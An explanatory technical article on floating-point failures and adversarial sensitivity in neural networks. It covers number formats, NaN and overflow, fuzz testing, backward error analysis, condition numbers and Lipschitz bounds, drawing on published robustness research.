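# Numerical instability and adversarial sensitivity in neural networks: what fuzz testing shows about robustness

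## Floating-point numbers, classifiers and fuzz testing

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a training procedure fits to examples. Computers evaluate that function using arithmetic that keeps only a few digits of each number. A trained network can fail because this arithmetic breaks down, giving a result that is far from the function's true value or not a number at all. It can also fail when the arithmetic works properly, because the learned function gives a different answer after a tiny change to the input. Fuzz testing automatically searches for failures by generating many mutated inputs and running the software on them. In neural networks, it finds both kinds of failure but often doesn't distinguish between them, which makes it hard to judge how much it means when a test finds no failures.

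In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) trained a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images. It classified 98% of its validation images correctly, and no image in the collection caused a numerical error. Their fuzzer then altered some of those images and, in each of ten runs, found one that made the calculation return NaN ("not a number", the value a computer gives for operations such as 0/0). The result shows that a network with a good test score can still contain a numerical fault, but it doesn't show how common such faults are, because they had written one formula badly on purpose.

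The usual example of a learned function that changes too sharply is an image classifier that mislabels a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly and shifted its pixel values by an amount too small to see. The label changed from "panda" with 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3%, as Zhang and Li recount in *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Computing with more digits of precision would not have corrected the label.

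Newer models have not outgrown this. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered a photograph of a dog, again invisibly, and Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, reported a cat. Across their image pairs the substitution was complete in 38% of cases: the model named the false object, confirmed that it was there and denied the real one. (They had full access to the model, and the altered image did not have to survive compression or rescaling, so this measures the model's sensitivity more than the danger from a practical attack.)

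### Layers, logits and margins

The input to a network is a list of numbers $x$, for example the pixel values of an image. A layer multiplies the list by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a list of constants $b$ and applies a simple function $f$ to every entry:

$$h_1 = f(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad h_2 = f(W_2 h_1 + b_2), \qquad \ldots$$

A common choice for $f$ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is $\max(0, x)$. The intermediate values $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ are the network's activations. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also multiply together matrices computed from the input, in a step called attention. With or without attention, most of the computation is matrix multiplication. Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum of products, and rounding errors mostly build up in those sums.

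The last layer of a classifier returns one raw score per class, the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_K}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. A language model does the same with one logit for every token (word or piece of a word) that could come next.

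The classifier's answer is the class with the largest logit, and the margin is the gap between the largest and second-largest logits, here 2. If every logit moves by less than half the margin, the answer cannot change, whether the cause is a rounding error or a deliberately altered pixel. When the margin is tiny, even a small change from either cause can exceed this limit and change the answer.

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_{\text{true}}$, where $p_{\text{true}}$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is.

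### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most real numbers in a binary version of scientific notation, with a sign, a significand (the digits) and an exponent (where the point goes). With a significand of $p$ bits, many ordinary numbers cannot be stored exactly. Goldberg's *What Every Computer Scientist Should Know About Floating-Point Arithmetic* uses the standard example of 0.1, whose binary digits repeat for ever, so the computer stores a nearby number instead. The gap between representable numbers also doubles at every power of two. In a toy format with $p = 3$, the numbers from 2 up to 4 are 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, and those from 4 up to 8 are 4, 5, 6 and 7.

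The IEEE-754 standard, adopted in 1985, fixed how rounding works. The result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division must be what one would get by computing exactly and then rounding. By default that means rounding to the nearest representable number, and a tie goes to the neighbour whose significand is even. As long as the result stays within the format's normal range, this gives the rule on which most error analysis rests:

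$$\text{computed}(a \circ b) = (a \circ b)(1 + \delta), \qquad |\delta| \le u = 2^{-p}$$

The symbol $\circ$ stands for any of the four operations, and $u$ is the unit roundoff, the largest relative error from a single rounding. In *Floating-point arithmetic*, Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues (2023) warn that the special matrix units in machine-learning chips often lack clear documentation of their arithmetic, which makes it very hard to prove anything about a program that runs on them.

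Exponents also have a limited range. A result too large for the format overflows, and under default rounding the computer returns infinity. A result too close to zero underflows, which means it loses digits or, if it is small enough, becomes 0. Operations with no sensible value, such as 0/0, ∞/∞, ∞ − ∞ or 0 × ∞, return NaN, and the program keeps running. Arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN, so a single NaN early in a network can spread to a whole row of activations in the next matrix product. Infinity and NaN are called non-finite values.

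Neural networks mostly run in FP32, FP16, BF16 or a mixture of these formats. FP32 is ordinary single precision. FP16 and BF16 take half as much memory as FP32 and run faster.

| Format | Significand bits (with the implicit leading 1) | Unit roundoff | Next number above 1 | Smallest normal number | Largest finite number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 0.00000006 | 1.00000012 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
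| FP16 | 11 | 0.0005 | 1.00098 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 0.004 | 1.0078 | 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

BF16 has nearly the same range as FP32 but less precision, so it can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. FP16 is eight times more precise than BF16, but it overflows at much smaller values. For example, given two logits of 12, softmax should return one half for each. In FP16, $e^{12} \approx 162{,}755$ overflows to infinity, so computing the formula directly gives ∞/∞, which is NaN. Subtracting the largest logit from every logit first avoids this overflow by keeping every exponential at or below 1, and it doesn't change the probabilities.

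The loss can also fail when a probability underflows to 0, because the logarithm of 0 is −∞. A common way to write cross-entropy sums over all classes and multiplies each wrong class's log-probability by 0. Since 0 × (−∞) is NaN, the loss can be NaN even when the network's answer is right. Odena and Goodfellow put their deliberate fault in the loss, but such faults also occur by accident. *Orion* (2026), a paper on training language models on Apple's Neural Engine chip, traces NaN losses to activations that overflowed FP16 and passed through softmax and cross-entropy as infinities.

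Some real networks stay far below the FP16 ceiling, while others exceed it. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026) tested five weather-forecasting networks on 52 dates and reports largest values from 120 to 1,733, depending on the network. In the tests in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026), no language model's values exceeded 1,024. But in *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference*, Cheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) found overflow in the attention step of the language model Qwen2-7B and of a video generator. *What Input Resolution Is Required for Bird Species Identification* (2026) reports activations of 356,409 in the vision network DINOv2-L, 5.4 times the limit. The FP16 build of that network returned the same output for every image, but it ran in half the time of the correct build and so would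 have scored better in a speed test.

Numerical failures depend on the input as well as the network. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar whose output became a stream of asterisks once the context passed about 5,000 tokens on an FP16 graphics chip. The same prompt worked in FP32, which traces the fault to FP16, though not to overflow specifically. *GPU-Accelerated Optimization of Transformer-Based Neural Networks for Real-Time Inference* (Mukherjee and Cha, 2026) reports a small study in which GPT-2, an older language model, produced NaN about six times as often on real Wikipedia text as on random tokens, so testing only with random input would have badly underestimated the problem.

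### Why the order of a sum matters

In exact arithmetic one can add numbers in any order. In floating point one cannot, because each addition rounds before the next begins. In FP32,

$$(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24} = 0, \qquad (2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1 = 1.$$

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the order of operations can change the result. In FP32, $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ gives 0, while $(2^{24} - 2^{24}) + 1$ gives 1. Just above $2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$, FP32 numbers are 2 apart, so $2^{24} + 1$ falls exactly halfway between two of them. The tie rounds to the number with the even significand, which is $2^{24}$, and the 1 is lost before the subtraction. In the second expression, the large numbers cancel first, so the 1 is kept.

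Graphics processors (GPUs), on which most networks run, are fast because they add many numbers at once. A GPU may split a long sum across thousands of lanes and then combine the partial sums, while an ordinary processor may add the numbers in order. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a language-model training run built for outside auditing, notes that a program can give the same result every time on one machine but a result that differs in the last bits on a different GPU model, because the two chips group the sum differently.

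Some programs give different results when run repeatedly on the same machine. If each lane adds its partial sum to the total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on timing. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran one parallel sum ten times on the same numbers and got five different answers, which differed only around the seventeenth significant digit. When they fixed the order, all ten runs agreed. Those sums were in double precision, which has a 53-bit significand. BF16 has an 8-bit significand, so its rounding differences are much larger (256 + 1 − 256 gives 0). This is one reason hardware commonly keeps the running total of a matrix product in FP32.

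### Measuring a small change

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1, and one step is then 1/255, or about 0.004. A perturbation $\delta$ is the list of changes to those values, and there are two common ways to measure its size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \cdots + \delta_n^2}$$

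The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. All the inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of an image form a ball around it. The L-infinity ball is a box because each value can change independently of the others, by up to four steps in either direction when $\epsilon = 4/255$. The altered dog image that was classified as a cat lay within that box.

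The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders, so a figure for $\epsilon$ means little without its norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing all of them by 4/255 gives an L-infinity size of 0.016 and an L2 size of about 6.1, while changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in both norms. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and looked for the smallest change in L2. Goodfellow and colleagues chose L-infinity, arguing that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than the precision of the sensor.

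The scale of the pixel values matters too. The $\epsilon$ of 0.007 used for the panda image was equal to one step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion of the pixels. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\epsilon$ of 0.25. They allowed this plainly visible change because the digits are almost pure black and white and people can still read them.

Even the smallest of these boxes contains too many images to test them all. With $\epsilon = 1/255$, each value has up to three settings (one step down, unchanged or one step up), so the box around a 224 by 224 image can contain as many as $3^{150{,}528}$ images, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

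### How a conventional fuzzer works

Fuzzing got its name from a class project that Barton Miller assigned at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. The students fed random input to Unix utilities and crashed between a quarter and a third of them. Their test oracle, the rule that decides whether a run counts as a failure, was simply whether the program crashed or hung.

Later fuzzers added feedback. The best-known is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013; a community version, AFL++, has since taken over much of its use. AFL starts from a queue of valid example files and a copy of the program with small counters inserted at its branch points. It then repeats a loop:

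1. Take a file from the queue and trim it, if a shorter file exercises the same code.
2. Mutate it: flip bits, add or subtract small integers, overwrite bytes with awkward values such as zero or the largest integer, delete or copy blocks, or splice two files together.
3. Run the program on the mutant and record which jumps between blocks of code it made, and roughly how often.
4. If the program crashed or hung, save the mutant for a human to look at. If it made a jump that no earlier input had made, or made one a markedly different number of times, add the mutant to the queue.

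The last step makes this coverage-guided fuzzing, and it helps a great deal. Suppose a program rejects every file that does not begin with a particular four-byte signature. A random file passes about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the bytes one at a time, each correct byte takes execution down a new branch, and the fuzzer keeps that file. The fuzzer then needs a few hundred tries per byte, provided it mutates the right place.

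AFL gets almost no signal from code coverage in a neural network, because a picture of a 3 and a picture of an 8 go through the same multiplications and additions in the same order. Although ReLU can be written as an "if", hardware can compute it as a maximum without branching. The code for matrix multiplication contains many branches, but Odena and Goodfellow explain that most of them depend on the sizes of the matrices, which the network's design fixes in advance. The first valid image therefore runs nearly all the code that any image will. After that, AFL finds hardly any new inputs to keep, and its search moves back towards blind mutation of the original files.

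The crash rule also fails, because a NaN does not stop the program and "gibbon" is an ordinary output. A fuzzer for networks has to check the values the network computes, both to detect new behaviour and to determine what counts as a failure.

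## Conditioning and numerical stability

Numerical analysts use a measure called backward error to distinguish a failure of the arithmetic from a sensitive function. It originated in work by John von Neumann, Herman Goldstine and Alan Turing in the 1940s, and James Wilkinson developed and popularised it over the next two decades (Beuzeville, Boudier and colleagues, *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis*, 2021).

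### Forward and backward error

Write $f$ for the exact function, $x$ for the input, $y = f(x)$ for the exact answer and $\hat y$ for what the computer returns. The forward error is the distance from $\hat y$ to $y$. The backward error is the smallest input change that would make $\hat y$ exactly right. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, define both relative to the size of each entry:

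$$\varepsilon_{\text{fwd}} = \max_i \frac{|\hat y_i - y_i|}{|y_i|}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{bwd}} = \min\{\varepsilon : \hat y = f(x + \Delta x),\ |\Delta x_i| \le \varepsilon |x_i| \text{ for every } i\}$$

The condition number $\kappa$ belongs to the function alone and has nothing to do with how anyone computes it. It is the largest factor by which $f$ magnifies a small relative change in its input:

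$$\kappa(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0}\ \sup_{|\Delta x_i| \le \varepsilon |x_i|}\ \frac{1}{\varepsilon} \max_i \frac{|f_i(x + \Delta x) - f_i(x)|}{|f_i(x)|}$$

These definitions are componentwise, meaning that they compare each entry's change with that entry's own size. Normwise versions compare the length of the whole change with the length of the whole list. Either way, the three quantities obey one rule:

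$$\text{forward error} \lesssim \text{condition number} \times \text{backward error}$$

By definition, $\hat y$ is the exact answer to an input that differs from $x$ by the backward error, and $f$ magnifies that difference by at most about $\kappa$. This bound is approximate because $\kappa$ describes only very small changes.

In FP32, the sum $(2^{24} + 1) - 2^{24}$ comes out as 0 when the true answer is 1, a forward error of 100%. But 0 would be exactly right if the first two numbers were smaller, and the third larger, by one part in 33,554,433. This backward error is about half the unit roundoff, so the additions were as accurate as can be expected with 24 bits. The condition number of $a + b - c$ is $(|a| + |b| + |c|)/|a + b - c|$, which here is 33,554,433. Multiplying it by the backward error gives 1, which is the 100% forward error. The large error comes from the problem itself, which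 subtracts two nearly equal large numbers, and the other order of addition happened to avoid it.

An algorithm is backward stable if its backward error is a small multiple of the unit roundoff for every input. Kellison, Zielinski and colleagues (2025), who present *BEAN*, a programming language that derives such bounds automatically, quote a slogan that describes this as "exactly the right solution to nearly the right problem". Their standard example is the dot product, the sum of products from which matrix multiplication is built. For vectors with two entries, the computed result is the exact dot product of inputs that differ from the original ones by at most about 1.5 unit roundoffs. Yet if the true dot product is zero, the relative forward error can be arbitrarily large.

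Backward stability is sometimes too strict a requirement. A program can return a value that the exact function never takes, as Kellison (2025) points out in *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis*, and then no change to the input would make that value exact. For example, the activation function tanh is always below 1, but in FP32, tanh(10) = 0.999999996 rounds to 1. This result has no finite backward error, although it is off by only four parts in a billion. Numerical stability in the looser sense used here requires only that an algorithm's rounding errors affect the result no more than a tiny change in the input would.

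### A stable function and an unstable program

The cross-entropy loss needs the logarithm of a softmax probability. As a function of the logits, this is the log-softmax:

$$\ell_k(z) = z_k - \log\left(e^{z_1} + \cdots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

If every logit changes by at most $\delta$, then $\ell_k$ changes by at most $2\delta$, however many classes there are and however large the logits. Each exponential changes by a factor between $e^{-\delta}$ and $e^{\delta}$, and so does their sum, so the logarithm of the sum changes by at most $\delta$. The term $z_k$ also changes by at most $\delta$, which gives the bound of $2\delta$.

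Now take two classes with logits 0 and 110, and compute softmax first and the logarithm afterwards, in FP32. The program can even include the usual protection against overflow:

1. Subtract the largest logit, which leaves −110 and 0.
2. Take exponentials. The true value of $e^{-110}$ is about $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$, but the smallest positive number FP32 can hold is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the results are 0 and 1.
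3. Divide by the sum. The probabilities are 0 and 1.
4. Take logarithms, which gives −∞ and 0.
5. If the second class is correct, the cross-entropy sum is $-(0 \times (-\infty) + 1 \times 0)$, which is NaN.

The classifier was right, and its true loss was almost zero. If the first class had been correct, the program would have returned an infinite loss instead of the true value of 110.

The remedy is to compute the log-softmax in one piece, using an identity known as log-sum-exp. With $m$ the largest logit,

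$$\log \sum_j e^{z_j} = m + \log \sum_j e^{z_j - m}$$

For the same logits this gives 110 + log(0 + 1) = 110, and subtracting it from each logit gives −110 and 0. The exponential still underflows, but the program adds it to 1, and it is too small to change the rounded sum. In the unstable version, the same small error enters a logarithm whose slope at that point is about $6 \times 10^{47}$.

If we measure changes by the largest entry, the condition number of the log-softmax here is 2. By the rule about forward error, an infinite error must therefore come from the algorithm, and indeed no finite logits have a log-softmax of −∞. The log-sum-exp result is off by only about $1.7 \times 10^{-48}$, in its second entry. Rounding the input 110 to a neighbouring FP32 number would cause a far larger error.

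This defect appears only when the gap between the logits is large enough for the smaller probability to become 0. The threshold is about 104 in FP32 and about 17 in FP16. Ordinary test images may never produce a gap of 104. Double precision raises the threshold to about 745 but does not remove the defect.

### A sensitive function and an accurate program

A classifier that takes a single pixel $x$, between 0 and 1, and returns the logits $z_A = 512x$ and $z_B = 256$ illustrates the opposite case. At $x = 129/256$, or about 0.504, the logits are 258 and 256, so the answer is A. FP32 and BF16 both compute this without rounding, so the forward and backward errors are zero. Darkening the pixel by 1/128, about two steps of an 8-bit image, lowers $z_A$ to 254 and changes the answer to B, just as it would in exact arithmetic.

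The condition number depends on which output one measures. The logit $z_A$ is proportional to $x$, so its condition number is 1. The margin $512x - 256$ has condition number $258/2 = 129$, and reducing $x$ by one part in 129 brings the margin exactly to zero. The margin's condition number is the relevant one because the classification depends on the margin.

The rule about half the margin, which covers rounding errors and altered pixels alike, has a short proof. Let $a$ be the class with the largest logit and $m$ the margin, so that $z_a - z_b \ge m$ for every other class $b$. If each logit moves by at most $\delta$, then in the worst case $z_a$ falls by $\delta$ and $z_b$ rises by $\delta$:

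$$z'_a - z'_b \ \ge\ (z_a - \delta) - (z_b + \delta)\ \ge\ m - 2\delta$$

If $m > 2\delta$, the right-hand side is positive and class $a$ still has the largest logit, so the answer can change only when $m \le 2\delta$. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the answer stays the same when all the logits rise by the same amount.

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove the same kind of condition for changes to a network's weights, such as those that come from storing the weights with fewer bits. If the logits change by at most $L$ times as much as the weights do, both measured in the $p$-norm, then a change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights can alter a correct answer only when

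$$m \le 2^{(p-1)/p}\, L\, \|\Delta\theta\|_p$$

The factor tends to 2 as $p$ grows and the norm approaches L-infinity. Setting $\delta = L\|\Delta\theta\|$ then gives the condition above. In the L2 norm the factor is $\sqrt{2}$, because a change of fixed total length has to be split between the two logits.

A rounding error differs from an attack in the size of $\delta$. Suppose, for illustration, that rounding moves each logit by at most 0.001, while some permitted change to the image can move each by 3. If the classifier's margin is 2, the image change could alter the label but rounding could not. If the margin is 0.0015, either could, and a tester who sees only the changed label cannot tell which did. Recomputing both the original and the mutated image at higher precision usually identifies the cause. If the labels still differ, the function is sensitive there, whereas if they now agree,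 rounding caused the difference, which was possible only because the margin was so small.

### Adversarial examples as backward errors

Backward error analysis and adversarial attacks both look for the smallest input change $\Delta x$ that satisfies $F(x + \Delta x) = \hat y$, where $F$ is the network's map from images to logits. Here $\hat y$ is either the slightly wrong output a numerical analyst wants to explain or the wrong output an attacker wants to produce. *Adversarial attacks via backward error analysis* made this connection and derived attacks from it. Beerens and Higham (2023) set out the method in detail and extended it in *Adversarial Ink*.

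The exact problem generally has no formula for its solution, so the method replaces the network by a linear approximation. The Jacobian $\mathcal{A}$ is the matrix of slopes: its entry in row $k$ and column $i$ is the rate at which logit $k$ changes with pixel $i$. For MNIST it has 10 rows and 784 columns. For small changes,

$$F(x + \Delta x) \approx y + \mathcal{A}\,\Delta x$$

Given a desired output $\hat y$, the smallest change in the L2 norm with $\mathcal{A}\,\Delta x = \hat y - y$ is $\Delta x = \mathcal{A}^{\dagger}(\hat y - y)$, where $\mathcal{A}^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. An attacker does not need any particular $\hat y$, only one in which the target class $c$ has the largest logit. So the last step is to choose the cheapest:

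$$\min_{\hat y}\ \|\mathcal{A}^{\dagger}(\hat y - y)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat y_i \le \hat y_c \text{ for every } i$$

This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints and only ten unknowns, which standard software solves easily. Since the real network is not linear, the attack uses the solution as a direction and moves the image along it, clipping pixel values to between 0 and 1, until the label changes.

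A better version takes a tenth of the step and recomputes the Jacobian, about 30 times in all. Beerens and Higham found that this made the perturbations significantly smaller. On MNIST, they were slightly smaller than those from two established attacks. A solution can be optimal for the linear approximation without being the smallest change that fools the network, which qualifies the 2021 abstract's claim that its attacks are optimal by construction. Largely the same group later added information about the function's curvature in *Adversarial attacks via Sequential Quadratic Programming* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2022). They still had to start with linearised steps, because the curvature method on its own could fail to find an attack or find only a large one.

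The "ink" in *Adversarial Ink* comes from measuring backward error componentwise. Each pixel may change only by a fraction $v_i$ of its own value, so $\Delta x = Dv$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix with the pixel values on its diagonal. The problem becomes

$$\min_v\ \|v\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{A}Dv = \hat y - y$$

with $\hat y$ again free to be any output that favours the target class. The background of an MNIST image has value 0, and any fraction of 0 is 0, so only the pen strokes can change. Minimising the largest fraction gives every stroke pixel an incentive to change by the full amount, which leaves conspicuous grey patches. Beerens and Higham therefore also minimised $\|Dv\|_2$ under the same constraint, and the results look like the work of a blotchy pen. The choice of measure changed which mistakes were cheapest. When the attack could alter any pixel, the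 easiest wrong label for a 9 was most often 7 (42% of cases). When it could alter only the strokes it was 4 (63%), since fading the top of the loop turns a 9 into an open-topped 4.

Their attacks did not need access to the network's internals. They approximated the Jacobian by changing one pixel at a time by 0.001 and measuring how the logits changed, and the resulting attacks were essentially as good as those using the exact Jacobian. A fuzzer that can read logits can do the same, but each Jacobian takes 784 extra runs for an MNIST image and many more for a large photograph.

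If an adversarial example is a backward error, the condition number ought to say which images are easy to attack. Beerens and Higham tested this on 1,000 correctly classified MNIST images, using a small network with one hidden layer and 97% accuracy. Their normwise condition number was

$$\mu_2(x) = \frac{\|\mathcal{A}\|_2\,\|x\|_2}{\|F(x)\|_2}$$

where $\|\mathcal{A}\|_2$ is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can lengthen a vector. A higher condition number did tend to go with a smaller successful attack, but the correlation was only −0.52. For the two ink attacks and a componentwise condition number it was −0.33 and −0.34. In terms of a straight-line fit, that is about 27% of the variation in attack size for the normwise attack and 11 to 12% for the ink attacks.

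Beerens and Higham suggest that the ink attacks fit worse because their perturbations are larger, which makes the linear approximation less accurate. There is also a simpler problem with using $\mu_2$ here. Add 1,000 to every logit, and no probability, label or attack changes, but $\|F(x)\|_2$ grows and the condition number drops. It is a measure of how much the list of logits can change relative to its own size, while an attack only has to close one gap. The linearised attack size has the margin in it explicitly. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, derive it for changing class $r$ into class $s$:

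$$\|\Delta x\|_p \approx \frac{z_r - z_s}{\|\nabla z_r - \nabla z_s\|_q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The gradient $\nabla z_r$ is the row of the Jacobian for class $r$. In the one-pixel classifier this gives 2/512 = 1/256, which is exact because the classifier is linear.

### Where the analogy stops

The survey describes adversarial vulnerability as "an example of ill-conditioning", which is hard to dispute for small changes. However, a network may be vulnerable to attack even if rounding errors have little effect on it.

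An attacker changes every pixel in the direction that does the most harm, while rounding errors point in many directions and partly cancel. Bastounis and colleagues cite a result for linear and quadratic classifiers in which robustness to random changes exceeds robustness to the worst change by a factor proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of input values. For an MNIST image, $\sqrt{n}$ is 28, and for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is 388.

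Cancellation also shows up in the analysis of rounding itself. In their 2025 paper, Beuzeville and colleagues prove that the computed output of a network is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. In the worst case, the relative change to the weights of a layer with $n$ inputs is about

$$\left(n + \frac{\ell}{\kappa_\phi}\right) u$$

where $u$ is the unit roundoff, $\ell$ reflects how accurately the computer evaluates the activation function and $\kappa_\phi$ is that function's condition number. If the rounding errors behave like random errors with mean zero, $n$ shrinks to a small multiple of $\sqrt{n}$. If the weights are also scattered evenly around zero, as they often are after training, it shrinks to a constant. For a layer with 500 inputs in FP32, $nu$ is about 0.00003 and $\sqrt{n}\,u$ about 0.0000013. In BF16 the worst-case bound says nothing for more than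 255 inputs, because its proof requires $nu < 1$. (The term $\ell/\kappa_\phi$ can blow up where an activation function is nearly flat. That is the tanh(10) problem again, and it need not mean that the output is inaccurate.)

They tested these bounds on two small networks trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, by running each network in FP32 and comparing the results with double precision. The forward errors were about the same size, so comparing outputs alone would not have distinguished the networks. But the convolutional network, which applies small filters across the image, had about a tenth of the backward error of the fully connected one. Its condition number must therefore have been about ten times higher, which means the function it computes was more sensitive even though its arithmetic was more accurate.

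That sensitivity also covers changes to the weights, whereas an adversarial example changes only the input. A small change to the weights may have an effect that an attacker cannot reproduce with any small change to the picture, so a condition number for one kind of change does not necessarily measure sensitivity to the other.

Distance causes more trouble. A condition number is a limit as the change goes to zero, which suits FP32 rounding errors of a few parts in ten million. The changes in an attack are thousands of times larger. Consider a classifier whose margin is

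$$m(x) = 1 - 1000 \max(0,\ x - 0.51)$$

where a negative value means that the other class wins. At $x = 0.5$ the slope is zero, so the condition number is zero, and the linearised formula gives an infinite attack size. Yet at $x = 0.512$, about three steps of an 8-bit image away, the margin is −1. Networks built from ReLUs consist of linear pieces joined at corners like this one, and a condition number measured on one piece contains no information about the next.

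*Robust Low-Rank Training via Approximate Orthonormal Constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) shows that a network's worst condition number over all inputs is at most the product of the condition numbers of all its weight matrices and activation functions. This bound is usually much higher than the true value. Ten matrices with condition number 10 allow a factor of ten billion, which a network reaches only if the worst directions of all its layers line up. A matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest stretching factor, can also be high for a harmless reason. For example, a matrix that keeps one direction unchanged and shrinks another a thousandfold has condition number 1,000, but it never makes any change larger.

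An early experiment shows that condition numbers can be a misleading guide to robustness. In *Neural Networks in Adversarial Setting and Ill-Conditioned Weight Space*, Singh, Sinha and Krishnamurthy (2018) proposed that ill-conditioned weight matrices contribute to adversarial vulnerability, and added a training penalty to keep the condition numbers low. On MNIST, the penalty cut the largest condition number in a convolutional network from 17.6 to 3.7. Accuracy under a simple one-step attack with $\epsilon = 0.15$ rose from 48% to 68%, consistent with their proposal. But when they trained the same network on adversarial examples instead, the largest condition number rose to 121.8, and accuracy under the attack at $\epsilon = 0.3$ rose from 2% to 87%.

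The 87% is a doubtful measure of robustness because the attack was weak. When Singh and colleagues combined both kinds of training, accuracy under attack rose from 96.6% at $\epsilon = 0.1$ to 97.9% at $\epsilon = 0.3$. True robust accuracy cannot rise with $\epsilon$, since the larger box contains every image in the smaller one, so the attack must have missed some adversarial examples.

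## Why trained networks are sensitive to small input changes

A condition number measures how sensitive a network is near one input, but it doesn't explain why training so often produces a sensitive function. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2013, and their findings conflict less than the titles of their papers do. Some attribute the sensitivity to the way networks add and multiply, and others to the data they learn from.

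### Growth from layer to layer

Each layer of a network can enlarge a change before passing it on. A function $F$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ if

$$\|F(x + \delta) - F(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every input $x$ and every change $\delta$, however large. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ and applies a ReLU, $L$ is at most the norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which $W$ can lengthen a vector. The ReLU adds nothing, because it never moves two numbers further apart. When one layer feeds another their constants multiply, so a network with $K$ layers satisfies

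$$L \le \|W_1\| \times \|W_2\| \times \cdots \times \|W_K\|$$

Szegedy and colleagues calculated these norms for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Its five convolutional layers had norms of at most 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11, and its three fully connected layers 3.12, 4 and 4. None is alarming on its own, but their product is about 790,000, even without AlexNet's normalisation layers. *Parseval Networks* (2017) was written to address the general problem it describes, that the constant can grow exponentially with depth.

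If a network has Lipschitz constant $L$, no change to the input shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ can alter an answer with margin $m$. Evans and Tanner's condition gives a similar guarantee for changes to the weights. For a margin of 2 and $L = 790{,}000$, the input bound is 0.0000018. Even the smallest change to an 8-bit image, moving a single pixel by one step, has length 0.004, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

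Like the product bound on condition numbers, this bound is usually far above the true value. Suppose one matrix stretches the first axis by a factor of 10 and shrinks the second by the same factor, and the next matrix does the reverse. Each has norm 10, which gives a bound of 100, but together they leave every vector unchanged. ReLUs can loosen the bound further. The function $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$ is a two-layer network whose bound is 2, although its slope is never steeper than 1, because only one of the two units is active at a time. Computing the exact constant instead is NP-hard even for two layers, according to a proof cited in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021).

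Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small bound rules out adversarial examples, but a large one doesn't prove that any exist. The bound also doesn't explain why the same altered image fools different networks. The researchers split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. A network trained on one half misclassified 43% of the images altered to fool a network trained on the other, where the typical change was 0.1 per pixel. It misclassified 2.7% of images with random noise of the same size. Because the two networks had no training images in common, their shared weakness has to come from something other than the size of their weights.

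### Many small changes in the same direction

The norm of a matrix depends on how one measures the input change. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) gives the norm for L-infinity changes as the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. A row of 10,000 weights of size 0.01 has an L2 norm of 1, but its absolute weights add up to 100. Goodfellow and colleagues based their explanation of adversarial examples on this difference.

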